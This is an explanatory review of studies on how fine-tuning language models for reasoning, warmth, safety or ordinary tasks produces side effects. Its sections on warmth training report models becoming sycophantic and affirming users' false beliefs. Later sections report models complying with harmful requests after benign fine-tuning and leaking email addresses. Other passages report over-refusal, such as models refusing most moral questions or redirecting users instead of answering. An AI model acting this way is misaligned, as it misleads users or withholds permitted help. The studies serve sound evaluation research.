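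Some newer models lean toward "no" rather than "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. A neutral version asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", while another asked "Is this clause valid?" and allowed only yes or no. In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, four of the five models still leaned toward "no", although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

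Neither study compared models before and after fine-tuning, so neither tests the explanation directly. But they show that the leaning toward "yes" or "no" can be large and differs between models. A model that leaned toward "no" would look unprejudiced but poor at moral judgment on the 2024 tests. Adding acceptable acts to the morality test and reversed statements to the stereotype test would distinguish a change in leaning from a change in judgment.

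### Tracing a side effect to training examples

Li and colleagues also estimated which training examples caused each change. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for 100,000 examples. An influence function estimates the outcome from gradients instead. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test item $z'$ is

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

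where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on one item and $H$ is the curvature matrix of the training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this is the dot product that governs a single training step, with a minus sign, so a negative value means that the example lowers the loss on the test item. The factor $H^{-1}$ adjusts for curvature, and the researchers approximated it because nobody can invert such a matrix for billions of weights.

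They tested on pairs of the model's own outputs, one from before a training stage and one from after, so the scores describe the change that actually occurred. PPO trains the model on the reward model's scores, so for that stage they traced influence on the reward model. They then flipped the sign of each influence value, divided by the largest, and averaged over the training set to get a contribution score between −1 and 1.

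For supervised fine-tuning of the largest Pythia model, the average contribution to the change in truthfulness was only 0.021, because a few examples had most of the influence. In such cases, deleting those examples might be an easy way to remove the side effect. Deleting a few examples would not remove it if thousands each contributed a little.

The researchers picked some examples that looked harmful to them, and the scores mostly matched their expectations. They didn't delete the high-scoring examples and retrain, which would have been a much stronger check. The approximation also works best for LoRA, so they had to compress each model's weight changes into that form after ordinary training. The scores are a reasonable way to choose which examples to inspect, but they don't establish what caused the side effects.

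### Tests on newer models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repetition on newer models, though it studies a different kind of training. It compares open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason step by step to the versions from before that training. Some of the reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, some by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and some by distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The table gives percentages, except for toxicity, which is a score from 0 to 100.

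| Measure | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to judge | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The pattern is nearly the reverse of the older one. Toxicity, which hardly changed in 2024, more than doubled with imitation. Stereotyping, which had risen mainly during supervised fine-tuning, now rose with the other two methods. Moral judgment got worse with all three. A language model judged whether responses were stereotyped, so the stereotyping result doesn't depend on counting "yes" answers.

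Some of the harm from imitation looks like general damage. Models trained by imitation answered almost no questions about current events correctly and refused about three quarters of them, including questions about events from before their training data ended. Distillation had a more selective effect. When the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose personal data, leaks fell from 22.4% to 5.1% with distillation but rose to 82.7% with imitation.

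Kini and colleagues argue that side effects grow as a model drifts from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, but their figures only partly support this. On toxicity prompts, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had drifted slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), yet on average toxicity rose much less with distillation.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides newer evidence on truthfulness that is closer to the original finding and doesn't rely on the multiple-choice format. In its experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

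Varying the amount of one type of training data gives cleaner evidence than comparing finished models. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) added increasing amounts of privacy data to DPO training while keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data fixed. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, accuracy on harmlessness comparisons fell with each increase, while helpfulness stayed about the same. Harmlessness accuracy did not fall steadily in a 2-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that such conflicts affect small models more.

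### Defenses against one risk and their effects on others

The first version of Meng and colleagues' study covered 14 defended models that other researchers had released. A later version adds 18 that the team made by applying six defenses to each of three small models. These were Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Two of the defenses target safety, two fairness and two privacy. They include DPO and several forms of unlearning, which is meant to erase particular knowledge or behavior.

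The team's method, CrossRiskEval, uses three scores for each of the three areas. The safety scores measure compliance with harmful requests, over-refusal and toxicity. The fairness scores measure errors in recognizing bias, agreement with stereotypes, and answers to questions that invite prejudice. The privacy scores measure how far the model's judgments of privacy differ from people's, how often it answers direct requests for private information, and how often it completes a sentence with a real person's email address.

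For each risk $k$, the team averages five runs before and five runs after the defense and computes a relative change:

$$\mathrm{RCR}_k=\frac{\bar P_k^{\text{after}}-\bar P_k^{\text{before}}}{\max\!\left(\bar P_k^{\text{before}},\,0.001\right)}\times 100\%.$$

The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero. Rises that are significant at the 5% level count as conflicts, and significant falls count as synergies. The first version of the study called all other results "neutral". The later version calls them "inconclusive", which is more accurate because a noisy test can miss a real change.

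The later version leaves out small changes from very low starting scores and keeps 166 comparisons. Of these, 128 showed a significant change in a risk that the defense didn't target: 83 conflicts and 45 synergies. At least one conflict appeared in 29 of the 32 models. The defenses on the team's own models worked as intended and lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by at most 2.4 points, so severe general damage is unlikely to explain the results for those models.

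The next table groups the results for the team's 18 models by the area the defense targeted and the area where the change appeared.

| Target of the defense | Area measured | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Fairness defenses usually harmed privacy, while privacy defenses had mixed effects on fairness. The simple theory of a training step doesn't predict this asymmetry, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. A small step for fairness should therefore affect privacy as much as an equal step for privacy affects fairness. The asymmetry may arise because real defenses take many steps, which makes curvature important, and train on examples that only roughly represent the target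 property. It may also be specific to these methods, since there were only two defenses for each target.

Some of the harm to privacy was large. After one fairness defense, the correlation of the 1-billion-parameter Llama's privacy judgments with human judgments fell from 0.36 to 0.13. For one of the released models, a 13-billion-parameter Llama that its developers had edited to reduce gender bias, the correlation fell from 0.5 to almost zero.

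Developers can predict little about a method's side effects from the property it targets. One privacy defense increased the 1-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with harmful requests by 35%, while another reduced it by 8%. DPO for safety worsened that model's privacy judgments by 28% but slightly improved those of the other two models.

A single change in behavior can produce several conflicts. One fairness defense changes a model's weights by subtracting a direction associated with bias. Afterwards, the larger Llama and Gemma answered more requests for private information and more harmful requests, and refused fewer harmless ones. A lower tendency to refuse requests of any kind would explain all three changes. The table counts two of them as conflicts and one as a synergy, so the number of conflicts overstates the number of separate side effects. Similarly, a single drift toward answering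 "yes" could move two scores in the 2024 study.

### Refusing to discuss something and refraining from doing it

A test that asks directly for private information can miss other kinds of leak. Meng and colleagues test for leakage by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "the email address of" followed by a name, and checking whether the continuation contains the correct address. They sometimes put several real examples before the prompt.

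The results of the two tests differed most clearly after Safe Unlearning, a defense against attempts to get around a model's refusals. A released Mistral model answered no direct privacy questions before or after the defense, but the share of email addresses it completed correctly rose from 34% to 54%. The direct test could not have shown an improvement because the score was already perfect, and a developer who relied on it would have concluded that privacy was intact.

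The same defense made both of the team's Llama models less likely to answer direct questions but more likely to leak addresses. For the smaller Llama, answers to direct questions fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, while leaks rose from 20% to 23%. For Gemma, answers to direct questions rose from 2% to 31% while leaks stayed at 52%, so neither score can be used to infer the other.

DPO for safety reduced both direct answers and leaks in all three of the team's models, so this gap is not inevitable. The gap may depend on whether a defense changes only how the model responds to recognizable requests or also what it writes when continuing ordinary text.

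On fairness, the defended Mistral model still refused every question that invited prejudice, but its rate of agreement with stereotypes rose from 19% to 49%. Agreement tests have the weakness described above, so some of this rise may be a shift toward answering "yes". Here too, a test that counts only refusals would have missed the rise, whatever its cause.

### Neurons that affect two risks

Meng and colleagues looked for a mechanism in seven cases. The defense had raised another risk in five cases, though only slightly in one, and lowered another risk in the other two. They represented each risk by the probability of a single word, such as "Sure" in response to a harmful request. They then ranked neurons by their contribution to that probability across 200 prompts and kept the top 0.3% to 2.2%.

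The team raised and then lowered the activity of each neuron that appeared on the lists for both the target risk and the affected risk, and recorded how the probability of each risk changed. A neuron is "conflict-entangled" if more activity reduces one risk and increases the other. Each case had between 30 and 185 such neurons. This is a finer test than Tanwar and Atanasova's, which switched off or copied whole groups of shared neurons.

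The team next reset the conflict-entangled neurons in the defended models to their activity from before the defense. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a privacy defense had raised the probability of the compliant first word from 0.24 to 0.31, and resetting 83 neurons brought it back to 0.24. Across the five conflict cases, the reset reversed between 22% and 95% of the increase, while resetting similar neurons chosen at random reversed almost none. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the side effect. At the lower end of that range, though, most of the increase has other causes, and the first word of a response is only a rough measure of risk.

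Based on this finding, the team retrained the defenses with the weights of the conflict-entangled neurons fixed, continuing until each defense met its original goal. In the Llama case, the original defense had raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 37% to 50%. With those weights fixed, the rate rose only to 42%. The other affected risks improved too.

In Gemma, freezing reduced the affected risk below its level before any defense was applied, so it must have done more than prevent the conflict. The team reports no comparison with freezing random neurons, which would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right ones. A developer also has to name the second risk in advance to find the neurons, so the method can repair a regression that someone has noticed or suspects. Developers still need a test to detect a silent regression.

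### How much weight the numbers can bear

The five runs in each comparison vary the random choice of words in a model's responses but not its training, so a significant result means that one particular defended model differs from its starting point. Another training run with the same defense might give a different profile.

For some released models, the five scores were identical to three decimal places, as happens at a temperature of 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word. Five such runs give no more information than one, and because their scores don't vary, the t-test can make even a trivial difference look certain.

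Relative changes exaggerate effects on rare failures. Meng and colleagues cite a 33.5% fall in Gemma's answers to direct privacy questions as a synergy, but the rate fell only from 2.4% to 1.6%. Their rule for low starting scores would exclude this comparison from the totals. By contrast, the larger Llama answered the same questions 68% more often after a fairness defense, a rise of 31 percentage points.

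The team didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so individual cells of the table are less reliable than the overall finding. If no defense had any side effects, about eight of the 166 tests would still come out significant by chance, far fewer than the 128 observed.

As a control in four cases, the team fine-tuned the same base model on school mathematics with a similar number of steps and learning rate. This harmless training raised or lowered the risk scores by 6% to 20%. The defenses had raised the same scores by 20% to 56%, more than the control did in every case. But many of the conflicts elsewhere in the study are changes of less than 10%, which training on mathematics can also produce.

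The two versions of the study also report different results for some of the same models. The fairness-trained Mistral model completed prompts with real email addresses 71% more often than its base model in the first version and 39.5% more often in the later one. The reported increase in its compliance with harmful requests grew from 8.6% to 29.2% between versions. For Zephyr after the removal of hazardous knowledge, the rise in leaks shrank from 27% to 7.7%, and the 37% fall in answers to direct privacy questions disappeared.

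## Experiments that train models to sound warmer

The defenses that Meng and colleagues studied were safety measures, so anyone who applied them had a reason to run safety tests afterwards. Developers may see less reason to run those tests after training for a friendlier tone, which looks like a matter of style. Companion services such as Replika design their models for friendship and intimacy, and developers of general chatbots also want their models to seem caring. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to sound warmer also changes what it tells people.

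### Training and testing the warm models

The researchers started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They filtered out unsuitable content and sorted the rest by type, such as factual questions, creative writing and requests that ChatGPT had refused. They sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. They kept the refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing.

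GPT-4o then rewrote every response to sound like a message from the user's closest friend. The team instructed it to show empathy, reassure the user and validate their feelings, while preserving every fact and adding little length. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten responses: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o itself. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the team compared each original model with its version after two passes.

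The models answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), along with 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded their free-text answers. Warm models had higher error rates on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression adjusting for task and model, the average rise was 7.43 points. The average relative increase was 60%, because the original models had low error rates on some tasks.

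Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, give the example of a model asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original version answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm version answered that some people believe the landings were authentic while others have doubts.

The grading was lenient toward vague answers, since GPT-4o was told to accept a response if any part of it matched the correct answer. Its grades agreed with one human rater's on 90% of a sample and with another's on 86%. Overly strict grading is therefore unlikely to explain the extra errors.

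### Where the "10 to 30 points" come from

The paper's abstract gives a rise in error rate of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.43. The larger figures come from particular models and kinds of message. The researchers modified the questions by adding statements that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the chatbot, or high or low stakes. They also tested each version with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The appendix to the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues lists results for each model under all 18 conditions. The table shows how many points the error rate rose in four of them.

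| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The rise reaches 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, mostly with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The Llama models reach 10 points only when the user is sad, and the largest rise listed for GPT-4o is about 8 points. Only Qwen-32B has rises above 20 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, not a typical model. The press release by Rocher and colleagues gives the range as 10 to 30 "per cent more mistakes", which describes a relative increase instead of a rise in points and is lower than the 60% relative increase in the paper.

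When users expressed sadness, the average gap between warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points. The preprint described this as nearly a doubling because it used a lower baseline of 6.8 points, and the journal version corrected it to a 60% increase. For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, however, the gap was narrower with sad users than on plain questions.

Sadness changed the original models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The gap widened because the warm versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-8B each lost about 12 points when the user was sad, and the warm Llama-70B lost about 7. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the average gap, while admiration for the chatbot narrowed it to 5.24 points. The warm Llama-8B is the clearest case of a silent regression, since a developer who tested it only on plain questions would have found almost no extra errors.

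When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Across the same contexts without a stated belief, the gap was 7.6 points. So about two thirds of the larger gap appears even when the user states no belief, and only the remaining 3.4 points are evidence of added sycophancy. The paper's other headline figure, that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, appears to combine the general rise in errors with the added sycophancy.

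### What the controls rule out

A general loss of ability is an unlikely cause. The team tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Llama-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, but no other score on either test changed by more than 2.7 points.

A developer who relied on these standard tests would have approved four of the five warm models. The scores did not show which models had the worst problems. Qwen-32B improved slightly on MMLU but had the largest rises in errors with sad users. Llama-8B had the only large fall on MMLU and the smallest rise in errors on plain factual questions. Both tests require answers in a fixed form, which leaves less room for tone to affect the content, and neither includes a sad or mistaken user.

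On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusal rates stayed within 2 points of the originals. Weakened guardrails therefore don't explain the factual errors.

Response length explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm models' responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter responses contained slightly more errors. But the error rate rose by only 0.32 points for every 100 fewer characters, so adjusting for length lowered the average increase from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

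The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold responses stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, but this control has weaknesses. Cold training was unstable for GPT-4o and needed a lower learning rate. The cold instructions also asked for concise responses focused on information, and learning to respond that way might improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from training on the conversations themselves. Such an improvement is possible, since Llama-70B's cold version was 7 points more accurate than the original on plain questions.

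Giving a model a warm system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) tests, without any training, whether warmth reduces accuracy. In the preprint's figures, the results support the original claim for Qwen-32B but are evidence against it for Llama-70B. Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and got worse in only three of the 18 conditions, by less than 4 points.

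### The same conversations without the warmth

A more direct control is to train on the same responses without rewriting them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, with a larger sample of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on either the unchanged responses or warm versions of them. The table shows averages across the three models. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last row gives an empathy score from 1 to 5 for responses to counseling questions.

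| Test | Original model | Trained on unchanged responses | Trained on warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| GSM8K | 68 | 55 | 60 |
| Empathy | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on unchanged responses did as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth. This result is the most serious challenge to the original study, because the last two columns differ only in whether the responses were rewritten.

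Shi and colleagues' control is a poor guide to the original study, though, because their training caused broad damage that was mostly absent from that study. After training on unchanged responses, the DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55%, whereas mathematics scores stayed flat in the original study. This may be because Shi and colleagues used about five times as much training text, counting repeated passes, and a higher learning rate. Training newer models to imitate an old version of ChatGPT may also have made them worse.

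The tests also differed. Llama-8B scored 39% on GSM8K before any training, compared with 77% in the original study, probably because Shi and colleagues' prompts asked for only a number, without working. Answers on TriviaQA had to match exactly, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. Some of the losses may therefore come from a change in how the models format their answers.

The new control also didn't cover the conditions in which warm models had done worst. Shi and colleagues didn't test the ShareGPT-trained models with sad users. They did test sycophancy, but the original models already agreed with the user's opinion in at least 93% of cases, so the test had almost no room to show an increase.

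A second experiment reduced the mismatch between training and test questions by drawing 4,803 training questions from sources similar to the tests. GPT-4o answered them either warmly throughout or in a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm for mistaken claims. After uniformly warm training, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA stayed within 3 points of the original models' scores. This is good evidence that warm training data need not reduce factual accuracy. However, the models had been trained on questions from the training sets of some of these tests, which could hide a loss. They also gained little warmth on the counseling test, where two models improved slightly and one got worse, although other measures of empathy showed more consistent gains.

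The same experiment also contains evidence against the paper's title. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained on the same questions but with varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. Their firm responses to mistaken claims may explain part of the gap, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the view that tone is harmless.

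A small reinforcement learning experiment had a similar result. Shi and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters mainly for empathy, and its counseling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, while most of its other scores hardly changed. The result is preliminary because they trained only one model once, but the experiment didn't use ShareGPT or rewritten responses.

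No one has yet trained the original five models on the unmodified 1,617 conversations and then tested them with sad and mistaken users. There is good evidence that warmth training can reduce accuracy, but without this experiment nobody knows how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth.

### Whether the rewriting taught the models to soften facts

The extra errors might also come from mistakes that GPT-4o introduced when it rewrote the responses. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the 3,667 warm responses with the originals. Even if they found no changed facts in that sample, the true rate could be as high as 6%, or more than 200 responses. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) also used GPT-4o to rewrite conversations, though with different instructions. They checked 100 examples and judged that five had not preserved the content.

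The cold models provide some evidence that lost facts weren't the main problem. According to the preprint's appendix, Ibrahim and colleagues produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the rewriting that added warmth had dropped or distorted a fact, the cold version would usually have had the same error, yet the cold models remained accurate.

Softened wording is harder to rule out. The warm instructions asked for "gentle comfort" with challenging information, and the cold instructions told GPT-4o to remove reassurance, which could also remove vague wording. The warm models may therefore have learned to blur unwelcome facts because their training examples did. The moon-landing response looks like an example of this. If the warm models did learn this way, the study measured the effect of warmth as GPT-4o writes it, and training examples from a better writer might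 avoid the loss.

Other mistakes don't look like softening. The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. In its first message of a conversation, the warm Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up. It may have learned this from the long conversations in ShareGPT, which would fit Shi and colleagues' explanation. To measure the role of rewriting, researchers could compare each original response with its rewrite claim by claim, discard the pairs whose content or certainty changed, and retrain the models on the rest.

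### Attempts to keep warmth without the loss

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang tried something similar, but studied harmful requests rather than factual errors. They first applied the original warmth training to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests rose in two, whereas the original study had found stable refusal rates.

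The difference may come from the training, since Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times as high. They also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could misclassify refusals worded more warmly. Neither their study nor the original had a control that left both sides of the conversations unchanged, so the increase can't be attributed to warmth alone.

To fix this, they used GPT-4o to rewrite both sides of the conversation, making the users blunt, skeptical and resistant to pressure, and the assistant warm and calming. The idea is that warmth and compliance nearly always occur together in friendly conversations, so a model learns them as one behavior. A difficult user gives the assistant a chance to stay warm without simply complying.

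This version complied with fewer harmful requests than the ordinary warm version in all four models, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. All four remained warmer than the originals, but the Llama and Mistral models gained only about half as much warmth as they did in the ordinary warm version. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, safety improved but two models became colder than before training.

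MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points with the full method. Cheung and Yang didn't test sycophancy or open-ended factual questions, so their results don't show whether the method would prevent the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

Prompting is an easier remedy, but its results are uneven. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-8B the warm system prompt from the original study, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58%. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised the score to 80% and still made counseling responses slightly more empathetic than the baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects preserved factual accuracy but lowered the empathy score below the baseline, even though the empathy test consisted entirely of counseling questions.

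### How a user's emotions affect accuracy

Without warmth training, a user's mood seems to have little effect on most factual answers. In the warmth study, the original models' answers hardly changed when users were sad. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) likewise found that adding emotional statements to factual prompts changed accuracy by less than 2% on average.

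Shi and colleagues found larger effects on some tasks. Their EmoFact benchmark adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after an otherwise unchanged question. They tested three versions each of a Llama and a DeepSeek model, the original and the two from the second training experiment. TriviaQA scores fell by 1 to 5 points in all six versions. The original Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the question, which is a failure of helpfulness more than honesty. MASK scores rose in all six versions, so emotional messages didn't consistently make the models less honest.

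Warm training also did not make these models consistently more sensitive to emotion. The warm Llama lost only 4 points on medical reasoning, while the original Llama lost 14. This conflicts with the earlier finding about sadness, but the averages cover several emotions, and the warm training had increased the models' empathy only slightly.

Emotion seems to matter more when someone asks for advice on a question with no established correct answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports 324 conversations in which users were considering premature decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, six commercial models' endorsement of these decisions averaged 18.6 when the user was neutral and 31.5 when the user was distressed. The study used only three scenarios, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other decisions.

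Making a model less accommodating can cause it to withhold validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves validation. The models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, but seven of them failed at most 5.5% of the validation scenarios. A system prompt that emphasized facts reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made the models fail more of the validation scenarios, and about half of the new failures were severe.

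## Side effects of ordinary and narrow fine-tuning

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training on unchanged ChatGPT responses reduced the models' accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Part of an apparent trade-off between two properties may therefore result from fine-tuning on almost any data. Researchers have studied this effect most closely for refusals, because many companies adapt a finished model to their own task and assume it will remain as safe.

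### Harmless data and the loss of refusals

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Before and after one pass through the data, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses that received the worst rating.

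| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

Both models are now obsolete, but the result started a line of research. The damage varied by category, and the models' safety was consistently among the weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Adding 250 examples of safe behavior to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

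Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their safety training as they learned something new, or that the data may have pulled them toward helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Only the second explanation would be a trade-off between properties.

### Training a model on its own answers

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) later separated the effects of the data's content from those of the training procedure. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on equal amounts of Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds and saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. They measured safety by counting how often the models complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories. Compliance rose substantially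 in every combination of model and dataset.

In the control, the Llama model was trained on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose far less. With the Dolly questions, compliance fell after one pass, then ended slightly above where it started. So the weight updates did little harm in themselves, and most of the loss of safety came from training on answers that differed from the model's own.

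The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones, rather than from a loss of safeguards. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model learns little new from its own answers.

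The scores also varied between runs. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the random seed. When one fine-tuned model was asked twice to insult Asian students, its first response reprimanded the user and its second was racist abuse.

GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Its compliance with harmful requests fell when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service. The training log mentioned a safety evaluation, so OpenAI had probably added protections. These benefit customers, but they prevent researchers from isolating the effect of the training data.

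### How settings and tests change the conclusion

Researchers often choose arbitrarily how long to train a model, while developers usually keep the version that does best on the intended task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* follows the developers' practice. It trained four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets, with four LoRA settings and up to five passes over the data, and tested every saved version on 1,840 harmful prompts.

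Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered, while accuracy on the task kept rising. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, but the smallest Llama model was less safe on average. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful responses to 27% of the prompts before training on school mathematics and to 8.5% afterward. The cause of the recovery is unknown, and Fraser and colleagues didn't see a recovery in their models, where compliance kept rising or stayed high. But a study that stops after one pass may measure a model when it is least safe, and report a loss that the finished model wouldn't have.

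Some of the apparent losses were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous instructions. Llama Guard, the classifier that judged the responses, labeled many of these letters unsafe. The measured harmful rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. SafeLoRA lowered the smaller Qwen model's rate from 48.7% to 4.5% on the same task, but some of that drop may have occurred because the model went back to answering in full sentences.

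The choice of test affected the results even when the responses made sense. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts from BeaverTails. In the smallest Llama model, compliance rose between the first and last pass while harmfulness fell, which is possible because a model can comply with a request without giving the user anything dangerous. A developer with only one of these measurements could honestly report an improvement or a regression, depending on which one they had.

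### Training in other languages

If harmless data weakened safety simply by displacing earlier training, the same data in another language should have roughly the same effect. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, using 357 small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless questions and answers and translate them into eight languages, then fine-tuned separate copies on each version. They also translated SORRY-Bench, and native speakers checked the prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three of the models complied with before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

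| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same |
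| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After training in Hindi, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. With a gentler training setting, its compliance in Hindi rose slightly instead of falling. A larger Gemma model barely changed in English after English training. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, an increase the standard English test alone would not have detected.

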